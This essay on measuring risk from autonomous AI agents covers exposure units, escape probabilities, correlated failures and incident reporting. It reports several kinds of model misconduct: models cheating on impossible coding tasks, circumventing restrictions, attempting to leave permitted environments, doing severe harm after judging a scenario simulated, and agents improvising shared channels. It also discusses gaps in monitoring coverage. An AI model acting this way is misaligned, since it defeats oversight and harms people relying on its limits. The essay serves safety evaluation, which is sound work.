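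A trial also can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose 50 people a year try, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. That adds an expected 0.25 successful attacks a year. If the model also makes the attack seem easy enough that another 50 people try, the expected total rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, and most of that increase comes from the extra attempts.

A model's measured risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose five companies each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and using several of them gives no further advantage. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker could use one of the other four, but together the models add half a percentage point. A developer should report its model's added risk against both baselines. A company deciding whether to withdraw its model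 can reasonably compare it with competing models, but a government deciding whether to regulate all five needs to compare them with a world that has none of them.

### Looking for the equivalent of a mile

Safety analysts can compare two fleets of cars by crashes per mile, although the comparison is imperfect. AI agents have no unit as widely used as the mile. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 102 evaluations of agents and found 17 units for an attempt, including tool calls, turns and minutes.

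The same behavior can look common or rare depending on the unit used to count it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If the true figure were 0.01% and cases occurred at random, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain at least one case, which is close to the rate of severe evasion in the coding-session study.

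Rates per run have a similar problem, because longer runs give an agent more chances to fail. Bouke treats each attempt as having a chance of ending the run in one of several ways. The agent may complete the task, stop safely, or *escape*, meaning that it does something outside its permitted limits. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

P(escape) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

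where e is the chance of an escape on each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason. The table uses invented agents that all have a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt.

| Situation | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of completing the task on each attempt | 9% | 43% |
| Impossible task, and the agent never stops | 10% | 63% |
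| Impossible task, but a 4% chance of stopping on each attempt | 8% | 20% |

In a test with 10 attempts, the three situations look almost the same. With 100 attempts, the impossible task is about three times as dangerous if the agent never stops. Safety tests that use only short runs could therefore miss most of the danger in long ones, and an agent's willingness to give up matters about as much as its tendency to break rules.

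Real agents show signs of the same effect. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could refer the task to a human. In OpenAI's published figures on the Hugging Face breach, tasks that no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the agents' improvised message board. Counting these failures per impossible task may therefore be more useful than counting them per run.

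### Versions, copies and attackers

Waymo's software changes often enough to make pooled miles hard to interpret, and frontier models change faster and more. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severe harm fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a different set of simulated coding tasks, attempts to leave the permitted environment fell from 59% to zero. An assessor who kept using the old rates would greatly overstate the newer model's tendency to misbehave.

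A new model can also carry risks that earlier models did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying to find a way around it. Even millions of safe sessions with the earlier models would have given little warning of this behavior.

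Even models from the same family can differ in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from nine days in November 2026, including three versions of Google's Gemini 4. One of the three cheated in 8.0% of test runs and another in 18.6%, so a pooled rate would not describe either model accurately.

Identical copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure that day, but many failures are very unlikely. If they all fail under the same conditions, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that every copy fails that day, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so an assessor who reported only that number would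 hide the risk of all the copies failing at once.

Copies of an AI agent share faults, as cars with the same software do. Cars meet different traffic, but copies of an agent may receive the same task at the same moment and pass messages to each other. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, seven involved several agents, and in all seven the agents had improvised a channel for sharing information.

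Attackers cause a different problem, because they look for a model's weaknesses and then use them repeatedly. In a competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages trying to make models misbehave. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). But only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each.

The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Skill or effort must therefore have varied widely among participants. A rate per attempt is useful for comparing how well models resist the same attackers, but not for predicting how often a released model will be misused, because that depends on how many skilled attackers try and how long they persist.

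### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Unlike a car on a test track, a frontier model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers usually worry that it will behave better, but Anthropic's simulated exercise suggests that it can also behave worse. Mythos 5 did severe harm only after saying in its reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying that their environment was simulated.

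In the exercise they were right, so the 82% may overstate what Mythos 5 would do if it identified a risk to real people. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 had given the same reason for attacking real systems. A model that behaves badly whenever it classifies a situation as unreal is safe only if it can reliably distinguish real situations from unreal ones.

More realistic tests would help, but they also make it harder to distinguish the model's limits from the test's flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that messages written by an AI auditor may reveal that the conversation is simulated. Evaluators can compare runs in which the model comments on being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This check is only partly reliable, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Closely monitoring a limited release avoids the problem, but failures at that stage can affect real people.

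### What reports on agent failures should include

Bouke proposes a short list of fields for incident reports, based on what was missing from the 22 incidents.

| Field | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits | Impossible tasks seem to make failures more likely, but nine of the 22 reports left this unclear |
| Whether the agent had a way to stop, and whether it tried to use it | An agent that tried to stop and couldn't is different from one that kept going |
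| What allowed the action to take effect, such as open internet access | The operator can fix the environment without changing the model |
| How many agents took part, and how they shared information | Several failures may have a single cause |
| Dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure | A long delay may mean that similar failures are still undiscovered |

The second field would have changed how people read Anthropic's fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the run ended. A report stating only that the agent "continued" would have attributed a fault in the test software to the model, along with the model's own mistakes.

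The third field separates the agent's behavior from the environment's. Bouke writes the chance of an escape as a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and b is the chance that the attempt takes effect. In one evaluation, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only three (12%), because the safeguards stopped most of the attempts. The same agent could be far more dangerous in a less protected environment, even though the 12% success rate makes it look fairly safe.

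The environment let the action through in 20 of the 22 incidents. That figure can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because companies rarely publish reports of attempts they blocked.

The list of fields for incident reports also omits the number of comparable runs that ended without an incident, so even a complete report could lack the information needed to calculate a rate. Bouke asks for more from evaluations, including the unit of exposure, the limit on attempts and a separate count of blocked attempts. None of the 102 evaluations publicly reported everything needed to estimate all the probabilities in the model.

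Some of the fields also require judgment. When a second person classified the incidents independently, the two people agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task had been possible. Most of their disagreements were about whether a report contained enough information to decide, so asking developers to answer the question directly should help.

### From evidence to a release decision

Developers bring this evidence together in risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". No amount of ordinary use could confirm that directly, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate. The argument therefore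 has to combine evidence about how models behave with evidence about whether safeguards would catch them misbehaving.

Small changes to the evidence about safeguards can therefore matter a lot. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic corrected it to say that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. If, for example, an earlier filter passes on only 60% of serious cases and that component catches 90% of those it receives, the whole system catches 54%. It misses 46% of serious cases, not the 10% that the component's result alone would suggest.

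Risk reports can also miss a whole area of exposure. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A low alert rate from Anthropic's internal coding agents gave no information about those tests. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor runs as they happen.

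The release of Mythos 5 shows how an uncertain measurement can affect a decision. Anthropic trained two versions, one with training tasks that rewarded the model for respecting limits and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and later called removing the tasks a mistake.

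The decision wasn't careless, because Anthropic had some evidence that the tasks made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped. But finding no difference larger than the noise is weak evidence that two versions are equally safe, especially if the tests don't cover the situation where they differ. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits. Later experiments suggested that a broader set of such training tasks reduced the biased reasoning seen in the Mythos 5 incident.

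OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after internal use exposed failures that its tests had missed. It then replayed a small set of past cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

Pausing was the right response, and replaying real failures was a better test than inventing new ones. But the replay covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about and had used to design the safeguards. The weeks without a serious case are more independent evidence. A reader would need the number of sessions and the share of serious cases that the new monitor catches to judge how strong that evidence is.

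Outside evaluators can ask for those figures only if the developer gives them access to more than the finished report. Anthropic published its pilot report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. For the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic said it would show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This lets reviewers object if a company uses a claim of secrecy to withhold inconvenient evidence.

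METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents allows a broader investigation than METR and Redwood could conduct at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's first term is eight weeks, while the OpenAI investigation was limited to 18 days of activity.

Anthropic found runs that its July search had missed, including the fourth incident, while assembling transcripts for METR's outside review. If METR reads only the transcripts Anthropic selects, it will still depend on Anthropic's search. Drawing its own random sample from the original logs would let METR estimate how many other runs the search missed.
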